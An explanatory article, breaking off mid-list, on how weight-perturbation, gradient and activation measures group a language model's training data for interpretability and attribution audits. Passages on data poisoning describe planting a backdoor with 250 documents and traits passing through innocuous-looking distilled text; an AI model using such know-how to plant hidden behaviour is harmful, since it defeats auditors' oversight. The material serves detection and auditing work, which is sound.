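# Perturbation-based, gradient-based and activation-based measures of how a model groups its training data

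## What does it mean for a model to treat two documents alike?

A language model learns from a large collection of text by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Once trained, it may handle two documents in much the same way, but the documents it treats alike may not be the ones a person would group together. Researchers try to detect these groupings with similarity scores computed from the model itself. This work belongs to both interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, and training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training documents that influenced it. Auditors hope the scores will help them find text that an attacker planted, text that the model has memorised, and the sources of a particular skill.

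Consider three short documents:

- a French recipe: "Faites revenir l'oignon, ajoutez les lentilles et laissez mijoter une demi-heure."
- the same recipe in English: "Fry the onion, add the lentils and simmer for half an hour."
- a French legal notice: "Le locataire doit quitter les lieux sous trente jours" (the tenant must leave the premises within thirty days).

The two recipes belong together by content, but the French recipe belongs with the notice by language. A search tool that matched exact words would also pair the French recipe with the notice, because both contain "les" and the two recipes have no word in common. How a model treats the three texts is a separate question that can only be settled by experiment.

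Experiments so far support both answers. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each sentence. In the early, middle and late layers they report, about 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. This suggests that the model would group the French recipe with the notice because they share a language.

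In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) first found a similar pattern using 1,200 sentences in five languages and four small models. He then left the models unchanged but subtracted the few directions along which the vectors varied most before comparing them again, which brought sentences with the same meaning closer together. One test was to pick the sentence expressing the same property from 40 candidates in another language. Halfway through Llama 3.2 3B, the subtraction raised the success rate from 22.5% to 60.8%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

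*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) is compatible with Martins and Dunn. It reports that translations produce more similar internal states than unrelated sentences do, most clearly in the middle layers. But both the translations and the unrelated pairs match an English sentence with one in another language. The result shows that the English recipe is closer to the French recipe than to the French notice. It leaves open whether the French recipe is even closer to the French notice.

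### Weights, losses, gradients and activations

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The per-example loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts one document. It is lower when the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

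The loss depends on the model's weights. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases slightly. It is a vector in a space with one dimension per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction.

As a model processes a document, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation, or hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, each list has 2,048 numbers. To get one list per document, researchers usually average the lists across tokens or keep only the last token's list.

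Any such list of numbers is a vector. A similarity kernel is a table with a score for every pair of documents, computed from one vector or one function per document. For three documents, the table has nine cells. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computes a table of 100 million cells for 10,000 images.

A weight-perturbation measure tracks how closely two documents' losses rise and fall together when the model's weights change slightly. A gradient measure compares the directions in weight space that would most change each document's loss. An activation measure compares the internal vectors the model computes while processing each document.

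### How normalising a score can change the neighbours

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the French recipe, (2, 2) for the English recipe and (6, −2) for the notice. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For the two recipes it is 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. For the French recipe and the notice it is 2×6 + 1×(−2) = 10, so the French recipe is closer to the notice by this measure. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 0.95 for the two recipes and 0.71 for the French recipe and the notice, so the French recipe is closer to the English recipe by cosine.

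Both figures are correct. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that one small training step on a document lowers another document's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of their gradients. With a step size of 0.01, training on the notice would cut the French recipe's loss by about 0.10, and training on the English recipe would cut it by about 0.06. The notice has the bigger effect because its gradient is so large, even though the English recipe's gradient is closer in direction to the French recipe's.

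Covariance and correlation stand in the same relation. Suppose someone nudges the toy model's weights in four different ways and records the losses:

| | Nudge 1 | Nudge 2 | Nudge 3 | Nudge 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| English recipe | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Legal notice | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

The covariance of two documents is the average, over all the nudges, of the product of their losses' departures from their own means. The French recipe has a covariance of 0.0075 with its translation and 0.02 with the notice. Correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviation of each loss, which measures how widely that loss swings, and the scores become 0.95 and 0.45. The notice had the larger covariance only because its loss moves so much under any nudge. The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is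 this calculation with many random nudges instead of four, and they often use the correlation for analysis and for mapping the data.

In real models, the choice between the dot product and the cosine can determine whether a method works. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared gradients for factual questions with gradients for all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. Each ranking of the passages received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher the nearer the first passage stating the fact was to the top. The dot product scored 0.003 and the cosine 0.252. Without normalisation, long, irrelevant passages often ranked at the top because their gradients tend to be large.

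Raw dot products between gradients can also favour short texts. Chang and colleagues summed the gradients of a passage's tokens, but *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training data, averages them, and an averaged gradient shrinks as the text gets longer. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found the same shrinkage, roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of the length. An auditor who skips normalisation may therefore sort documents partly by length, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the token gradients are summed or averaged.

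Activation-based measures are no more reliable. When Godoy Ortiz rescaled each direction by how much the activation vectors varied along it, exact translations were still the closest pairs, but free rewordings of the same idea ended up farther apart than sentences on unrelated subjects.

### Changing the weights and changing the data

Perturbing a model's weights means changing them slightly after training and recording how each document's loss changes. This is easy to confuse with perturbing the data, which means removing a document from the training set, retraining, and comparing the new model with the original. Researchers judge all three measures, including weight perturbation, by how well they predict the results of retraining.

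Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example at a time, the "conceptual gold standard". But it requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so one comparison proves little. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds. For each seed it trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one example missing, for 2,550 training runs in all.

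Some versions of this test need less compute. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses training data that contains false facts, such as Canada in place of Italy. Its test removes the ten top-ranked documents for each entity, retrains once on the remaining data, and counts how often the model still gives the false answer. Even that took too much compute for Chang and colleagues, who worked with an 8-billion-parameter model. They instead took one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. This shows how the passage would affect the finished model, but gives only indirect evidence of its effect during training.

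A deeper difficulty is that "the effect of a document" has several exact meanings. Li and colleagues used a clothing-image classifier simple enough to compute such effects accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one training step, and again by the effect of giving each example slightly more weight and letting the model converge. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, and approximation error could not explain the difference.

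Retraining also produces a different model from the one under audit. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) says that retraining is an important target but not the only ground truth for explaining a particular trained model. That seems right, because a measure could accurately describe how the existing model groups its documents and still be poor at predicting what a new training run would do.

### Processing, cause and appearance

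People often confuse three questions: which documents the model processes alike, which training documents caused a behaviour, and which documents look alike to a reader. If the English recipe never appeared in the training data, the model may still process it just as it processes the French one, but the recipe cannot have caused anything the model does. Adam and colleagues' kernel accepts any pair of inputs, whether or not the model trained on them, and they warn that it reveals correlation, not causation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses activations to retrieve the training documents nearest to an output in the model's representation, but does not claim that those documents influenced the output.

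Training text can also cause a trait in a model even when a reader would see no resemblance between the two. In subliminal learning, for example, one model (the student) trains on text that another (the teacher) wrote and picks up the teacher's traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher with a fondness for owls generated completions, such as sequences of numbers, that made no reference to owls. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher came to like owls too, although neither a reader nor a search for the word "owl" would identify those numbers as the source.

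It is harder to show the reverse, that text can state a fact but do little to teach it. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a standard text-search score that counts shared words and doesn't use the model, beat every gradient method they tried at finding passages that state a given fact. Yet an extra training step on passages from their best gradient method raised the probability of the right answer over 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's passages. Many of the gradient method's passages named only one of the two things the fact connected, and perhaps reinforced a general tendency, such as answering "English" to questions about languages.

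Some of that gap may reflect weak gradient scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested methods on data where the documents supporting each query were known. TRAK, a popular gradient method, found about 90% of these documents when each fact had one, but under 10% when each fact had 50. BM25 did well throughout, though the test suited it because distinctive names linked each query to its documents. Still, a low gradient score for a document that plainly states the fact may be an error in the method.

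*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examines the nearest neighbours of individual training examples under several measures. Refusals of unsafe requests appeared near statements of the model's knowledge-cutoff date. The two share no topic, but in both the model is not carrying out an ordinary task. Gradients and activations both produced such neighbourhoods, but so did a separate text-embedding model that had no part in the training. The grouping may therefore reflect the form of the answers as much as anything specific to the model under study.

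### Why an auditor wants groups as well as single scores

Harmful data tends to come in batches. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model write gibberish. Planting the backdoor took 250 documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100 were not enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor would presumably survive if any one of them were removed, so leave-one-out retraining could give each of them a score near zero.

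Adding up the scores of single examples can overstate their effect as a group. Heo and colleagues give the example of two near-duplicates. Each looks influential alone, but adding both to the training data does about as much as adding one, so a simple sum counts the overlap twice. They added a term to the sum for each pair of examples in the group. Across six combinations of dataset and model, their estimates tracked the effect of removing whole groups substantially better than the simple sum did.

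An auditor may also not know what to look for. Computing an attribution score requires choosing a behaviour to trace, and as Egan and colleagues point out, the dangerous trait is the one that nobody specified or tested for. With a similarity kernel, the auditor can cluster all the documents without choosing a behaviour first, then read a few from any cluster that looks odd. Individual scores can then help the auditor decide which documents to delete, because a suspicious cluster may well include harmless ones.

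## How do weight perturbations group documents?

A large random perturbation of a model's weights tends to make the model worse at everything, so the losses on all documents rise together and the documents look more alike than they are. Adam and colleagues therefore build the loss kernel from perturbations that keep the model's overall loss low. If two documents' losses still rise and fall together under those perturbations, the model probably relies on some of the same weights for both.

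There is also a theoretical reason to look at a region of weights instead of a single point. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output, so the size of any one weight or gradient is partly arbitrary. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with this kind of redundancy, studies the whole set of nearby weights that perform about equally well.

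### Sampling weights near the trained model

Adam and colleagues draw weights w from a probability distribution with two factors:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

Here w\* denotes the trained weights and L the total loss on the training data. The first factor makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly it does so. The second factor is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on w\*. It makes weights far from w\* unlikely, and the localisation strength γ sets how quickly their probability falls with distance.

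If the loss follows a parabola with curvature h in some direction, the sampled weights spread out in that direction with a standard deviation of 1/√(βh + γ). With γ = 100, the spread is 0.01 in a steep direction where βh is 9,900, and 0.1 in a flat direction where h is zero. The samples spread ten times as far in the direction that hardly affects the loss, where only γ limits them.

Nobody can draw directly from such a distribution over millions of weights, so researchers approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same sampler and write each step as:

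w ← w − (ε/2) × [(nβ/m) × (sum of the gradients of m training examples) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise

The step size is ε, the training set has n examples, and each step uses a fresh random batch of m of them. The gradient term pulls the weights towards a lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the trained model, and Gaussian noise with variance ε keeps them moving. In practice, researchers tune nβ as a single number. For an image classifier, Adam and colleagues set it to 20, so the loss counted about as much as it would with a training set of 20 images. They set γ to 4,000, which gives each weight a spread of about 0.016 in directions where the loss is flat.

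They ran 15 separate chains of SGLD from the trained weights, discarded the first 100 steps of each, and kept 500 draws per chain. That gave them 7,500 slightly different versions of the network. They ran 10,000 images through every version and recorded one loss per image each time. Each image ended up with a list of 7,500 losses, and the kernel compares these lists:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

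R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) × K(z′, z′))

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on input z with weights w, K is the covariance and R is the correlation. If R is higher for the two recipes than for the French recipe and the legal notice, the model groups these texts by content.

### Why separate mechanisms give zero covariance

Adam and colleagues prove that two tasks have zero loss covariance if the model uses entirely different weights for them. Divide the weights into two sets, A and B. Assume that every loss on the first task depends only on A, and every loss on the second only on B. The proof has three steps:

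1. The total loss is a sum, L(w) = L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), so exp(−βL) is a product of one factor for A and one for B. The squared distance ‖w − w\*‖² is also a sum over the two sets, so the Gaussian splits in the same way.
2. The sampling distribution is therefore p_A(w_A) × p_B(w_B), which means that the draws of A and B are independent.
3. A loss that depends only on A is then independent of a loss that depends only on B. The average of their product equals the product of their averages, and the difference between those two quantities is the covariance, so it is zero.

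The paper adds that the assumption may be somewhat unrealistic, because real networks use the same weights for several purposes. Mechanisms might separate cleanly only after a change of coordinates.

A zero in the kernel doesn't establish separate mechanisms either, although it is consistent with them. For example, suppose the draws of a single weight w are symmetric about zero, and two losses equal 2 + w and 2 + w². Their covariance is zero even though both depend on w.

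### Tests on arithmetic and photographs

Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a case with a known answer. They trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on both addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 50 + 60 is 13, and 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Once the model had reached perfect accuracy on its training set, they computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division.

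The problems fell into two main clusters, one for each operation, and a small third cluster for divisions of zero. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those within an operation were much larger. Each problem's average rise in loss over the sampled weights was also measured, and the results were reduced to the one axis along which they varied most. That axis alone separated the operations with a ROC-AUC of 0.931, which is the chance of ranking a random pair of problems, one from each operation, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5.

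The result matches the theory, but the test was easy. Each operation had its own set of input tokens, so anyone could have sorted the problems by their tokens alone. It is also unclear whether the trained model keeps addition and division in separate weights.

For a less artificial case, they applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges those classes in a tree in which a terrier is a dog and a dog is a mammal. Training did not use this tree. Computing the kernel took three hours on four A100 graphics processors.

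Adam and colleagues mapped the 10,000 images with UMAP, a program that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Animals lay on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects each had their own area. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embryology of a Language Model* that such maps distort large distances, so counting neighbours directly gives better evidence. For each image, Adam and colleagues took the 30 most correlated neighbours, left out those with the same label, and checked how often the rest shared a branch of WordNet with the image. These neighbours shared a branch more often than chance would predict, especially for the more specific classes. Some neighbours had other things in common, such as a fluffy texture, a round shape or a cluttered room.

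They left out images with the same label because the last layer of a classifier has its own weights for each label, and noise in those weights moves the losses of all images with that label up or down together. Ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network were enough to recover every label perfectly, so that grouping came from the network's architecture and not from anything it had learned. Language models have the same problem because their final layer has weights for each possible next token. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) leaves out pairs with the same token when it computes scores for groups. An auditor who keeps these pairs may find two documents similar merely because they share common words.

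### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer and colleagues use the same sampled losses to measure how a training example affects something the model does. They represent this behavior with an observable, φ(w), which can be any number that depends on the weights but is usually the loss on a query, such as a test sentence. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which the average of φ over the sampled weights changes as one training example counts for more in the total loss.

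To compute it, give training example i a weight bᵢ, normally 1, so that the distribution contains the factor exp(−bᵢℓᵢ(w)). Differentiating the average of φ with respect to bᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ. The distribution must still add up to one, and that correction contributes the second term:

BIF = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

So the data can stay the same. In the toy example with four nudges, the French recipe and the legal notice had a loss covariance of 0.02, so their BIF is −0.02. Giving the notice 1% more weight would lower the recipe's average loss by about 0.0002.

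When φ is a loss, the BIF is the negative of the matching entry in the loss kernel. Researchers use the BIF to measure a training example's influence on a query, which can be any observable, and the loss kernel to compare any two inputs symmetrically.

The BIF is exact for a model drawn at random from the sampling distribution. Real training produces one set of weights by a different process, so only retraining can show how well the BIF's predictions apply to a trained model. Kreer and colleagues got better results from this test on images than on a small language model.

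They also computed the BIF between single tokens in Pythia-2.8B. Pythia is a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of prose, code and other text. After normalising the scores, they found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and "goals". These are illustrations, not a measured success rate, but they suggest that a model uses some of the same weights for a French word and its English translation, which would bring the two recipes closer together.

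### Susceptibilities: one response per attention head

A loss covariance gives no hint of where in the model the shared weights are. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure that does. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A susceptibility measures how strongly one head responds when a particular token in context gets more weight in the data. It is the same sort of covariance as the BIF, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, but its observable belongs to one part of the model:

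χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

In this formula, ℓ_xy is the loss on the next token y after the context x, and L is the average loss over all text. The observable φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the weights of head C move. In effect, the researcher perturbs the weights of head C and checks whether the loss on y rises more or less than L.

If perturbing a head's weights raises the loss on a token more than it raises the average loss, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict that token. If the token's loss rises less than the average, or falls, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably makes some other continuation more likely. Wang and colleagues measured this in a model with 3 million weights and 16 heads, which gave each token in context a list of 16 susceptibilities. Two tokens count as similar when their lists are similar.

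In that model, a single axis accounted for about 95% of the variation between lists. It ran from tokens that nearly all the heads supported to tokens that nearly all of them opposed. Finer groupings, such as numbers, brackets and the ends of words, appeared in the remaining variation. Wang and colleagues trained the model four times from different starting points and found much the same arrangement of tokens each time. The arrangement therefore depends more on the text and the architecture than on chance differences between training runs.

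### Patterns in the data

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why tokens should cluster. It starts with a hypothetical table that has a column for every context and a row for every possible next token. Each cell holds the probability of that token following that context in real text. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, breaks the table into simple components called modes, each of which pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations.

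The smallest example has three contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, the decomposition yields two modes. One captures what the contexts have in common, and the other contrasts capitalised words with new lines. The ambiguous context does not contribute to the second mode.

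A token's list of susceptibilities is then a weighted sum over pairs of context and continuation patterns:

χ(xy) = Σ s_αβ(xy) × χ_αβ − constant

The coefficient s_αβ(xy) measures how much the pair of patterns α and β accounts for y following x, and depends only on the text. The response χ_αβ depends on the model but not on the token. Two tokens therefore end up close together if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. They can also end up close together because the model has not learned the pattern that would distinguish them.

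The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model, including a bad one. Researchers also can't compute the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation. The link between a given cluster and a given mode therefore remains a hypothesis.

### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and used 400 draws of the weights to compute a list of 32 susceptibilities for each token. Before comparing the lists, they rescaled them and subtracted each token's average, which removes most of the axis from broad support to broad opposition.

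They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for sets of tokens with many links inside and few leading out. They measured this with conductance, roughly the share of a set's links that leave it, which is near 0 for a tight cluster and near 1 for a random set. They found 510 clusters, which a language model labelled, and the researchers checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens.

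If the clusters only reflected spelling, each token would always land in the same place. Several tokens split up according to the job they do:

| Token | Uses that fall in different clusters |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | multiplication; marking text for emphasis |
| Opening bracket | before the input of a function, as in f(x); before a multiple-choice option, as in (a) |
| Slash | fractions; dates; file paths and web addresses |
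| 00 | the minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens with the same role also clustered together. One cluster contained the letters h, u, y, o and w when they were variables after a multiplication sign. Another contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and a third contained "to", "on", "by" and "in" after passive verbs. About half of the clusters also matched features found in a slightly larger model using sparse autoencoders, a tool for analysing activations.

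These groups contain tokens, though, not documents. Many concern punctuation, code layout or the wording of maths exercises. An auditor can learn little from a cluster of opening brackets about whether two recipes belong together, and such formatting could dominate an average over all the tokens in a document.

The patterns recur in larger models. Gordon and colleagues kept the 510 clusters but recomputed the links between tokens using Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters remained cohesive in every model, with conductance well below that of random sets. When they searched the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters: 358 in the 31-million-weight model and between 241 and 311 in the others, including 249 in the largest. Most of these patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

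A more capable model probably hasn't learned fewer patterns. The paper suggests instead that sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows, that distances between longer lists are noisier, and that larger models respond to more modes at once, which blurs the clusters. The first test shows that old patterns persist, but neither test shows much about what only the larger models have learned.

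### Can the sampler be trusted?

The sampler's settings can change which neighbours an image has. When Adam and colleagues used a low γ on Inception-v1, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. As they raised γ, colour mattered less and WordNet categories mattered more. An auditor who tried only γ = 100 might have concluded that the network groups photographs largely by colour, even though at γ = 1,300 dogs were mostly grouped with other dogs. The kernel was stable between about γ = 900 and 1,500, which is some reassurance. But agreement between nearby settings can't show that they are the right ones, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose β or γ.

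Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show why β, the inverse temperature in SGLD, matters. The magnet was a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to match its neighbours. A wall with a single gap divided the grid in half. At a moderate temperature, a spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the wall was easy to detect. Near the critical temperature, where the whole grid starts to align, the ratio fell towards 1. At high temperatures both covariances were small. The wall was easy to detect only in a limited range of temperatures, and the choice of β could hide a real grouping in the same way.

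Gordon and colleagues tested whether the loss term is needed, since plain Gaussian noise would be simpler. When they set nβ to zero in Pythia-14M, they found 288 clusters instead of 510, and those clusters were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. In that model, at least, keeping the loss low brought out distinctions that did not appear with noise alone.

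That advantage may not carry over to larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the draws in Pythia-1B. With the usual localisation, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples described a rather different model from the one under study. When they tightened the localisation enough to preserve the predictions, the Gaussian term dominated the loss term and the draws amounted to noise around the trained weights.

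Ji and colleagues estimated a different quantity from similar samples and did not recompute anyone's clusters. But the problem they describe would affect any covariance computed from those samples, and it may be one reason the search found so few clusters in the larger Pythia models. They avoided it by changing one component at a time and keeping the samples inside a region where the predictions stayed the same. Trusting a kernel from a billion-weight model requires checking how far the sampled weights moved and whether the model still made the same predictions.

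Taking more draws reduces random error but not this kind of bias. Kreer and colleagues note that the usual guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, so even a long run can converge to the wrong answer. They found that their results on images were stable over a wide range of settings, but they consider finding good settings for language models an open problem.

The computation required limits how many documents an auditor can cover. Gordon and colleagues used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs at a time, for up to five days per model, to analyse 780,000 tokens in context. Each document needs a new pass through the model for each draw, so with 7,500 draws, as in the ImageNet experiment, the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 2.7 trillion passes. In practice an auditor would have to choose a sample or a shortlist first, and a random sample could easily miss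 250 poisoned documents.

Even with an accurate kernel, two documents' losses may move together because the model uses one mechanism for both, or because two separate mechanisms depend on a third. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend using the kernel to generate hypotheses for closer study. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to find the tokens that most engage the induction circuit, a group of heads that continue repeated sequences, and then changes the weight of those tokens in training to alter how the circuit forms. An auditor could similarly retrain the model with less of a suspicious cluster and see whether the behaviour weakens.

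## How do gradients group documents?

Measuring similarity with weight perturbations takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the model for each document. Computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the gradient approximates how any small change in the weights would affect the document's loss. By the simplest gradient measure, two documents are similar if training on one would lower the loss on the other.

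Suppose training takes one step on document A, with gradient g_A and step size η. The effect on document B follows in two lines:

1. The step changes the weights by −η × g_A.
2. For a small step, B's loss changes by its own gradient times that change, which is −η × (g_A · g_B).

The French recipe's gradient is (2, 1), so a training step on it with a step size of 0.01 moves the two weights by −0.02 and −0.01. The English recipe's gradient is (2, 2), so its loss changes by 2×(−0.02) + 2×(−0.01) = −0.06. The loss on a document with gradient (−1, 1) would rise by 0.01, because its gradient has a negative dot product with the French recipe's.

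The second line ignores curvature, which matters more as the steps get larger. If the English recipe's loss has a curvature of 10 along the step, the error is 0.0025 at a step size of 0.01 and 0.25 at a step size of 0.1, where the predicted fall is 0.6. Garima, Liu and colleagues checked the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Over many training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

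### Adding up the steps of a training run

TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced, adds up these effects over a whole training run. The ideal version records how much the loss on a test example falls each time training uses a given example. If each step uses one training example, these changes, summed over all training examples, exactly equal the total fall in the test example's loss.

That would require choosing the test example before training starts. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

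TracIn(A, B) = Σ η_t × g_A(w_t) · g_B(w_t)

Here w_t are the weights at checkpoint t and η_t is the step size around that time. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the two recipes have gradients of (4, 3) and (4, 2), and the step size is 0.02. The dot product of the gradients is 22, so this checkpoint contributes 0.02 × 22 = 0.44. The final checkpoint contributes 0.06, so the total is 0.50, most of it from early in training.

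The choice of checkpoints therefore affects the result. Garima and colleagues searched a set of small photographs for wrong labels. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned those classes at different times. Researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, a shortcut that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls GradDot. But on the handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did.

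The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by the typical size of recent gradients for that weight. If that size is 4 for the first toy weight and 1 for the second, a step on the notice moves the weights in proportion to (1.5, −2) instead of (6, −2). Its dot product with the French recipe drops from 10 to 1, while its dot product with the English recipe drops only from 6 to 3. Adam also averages in earlier gradients, so each step depends partly on the documents that came before. LESS, the data selection method, applies Adam's adjustment to the training examples' gradients before taking the cosine.

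### Influence functions and the Hessian

An influence function estimates a longer-term effect: how B's loss would change if A counted slightly more in the training data and the model settled at a new minimum. Let L be the average loss over the training data, and give A a small extra weight ε. The derivation has three steps:

1. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero, so ∇L(w) + ε × g_A(w) = 0.
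2. Differentiating with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, gives H × (dw/dε) + g_A = 0.
3. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹g_A, and B's loss changes at the rate −g_B · H⁻¹g_A.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks it in directions where the loss curves sharply and stretches it in flat directions, where changing the weights raises the loss on the rest of the training data only slightly.

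Suppose the toy model's loss has a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The table compares the French recipe with the other two documents. For every score except the cosine, a positive value means that more training on the other document would lower the French recipe's loss.

| Measure | English recipe | Legal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 6 | 10 |
| Cosine | 0.95 | 0.71 |
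| Adam-adjusted dot product | 3 | 1 |
| Inverse Hessian | 2.5 | −0.5 |

One plain gradient step on the notice would lower the French recipe's loss more than a step on the recipe's translation would. But if the notice were given more weight and the model were trained to convergence, the French recipe's loss would rise. Such reversals may help explain why Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between single-step effects and effects after convergence in their clothing classifier.

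The inverse of the Hessian may not exist in a real network. Consider a model that multiplies two weights, a and b, and has the loss (ab − 1)². Any pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly, so the minimum is a curve instead of a point. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 2. The loss is flat in the direction that raises a and lowers b equally, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero. Large networks have many such directions. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions.

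To fix this, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the weights. For standard losses, its curvature is never negative. They then add a positive number λ, the damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction has zero curvature. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w\*‖² for moving away from the trained weights, which resembles the localisation term in SGLD.

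The choice of λ can also change which documents are neighbours. With λ = 1, the toy scores are 1.44 for the English recipe and 0.33 for the notice, so the notice no longer harms the French recipe. With λ = 100, the scores are 0.057 and 0.091, and the notice ranks higher again. Heavy damping outweighs the differences in curvature, which restores the ranking by dot product.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the damped formula closely matches how the current model would adjust to a change in the data while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. The formula is therefore better suited to describing the existing model than to predicting the result of retraining from scratch.

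### EK-FAC and random projection

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries. EK-FAC is an approximation that never builds the full matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights, in four steps:

1. Treat each layer as independent of the others, so that the matrix splits into one block per layer.
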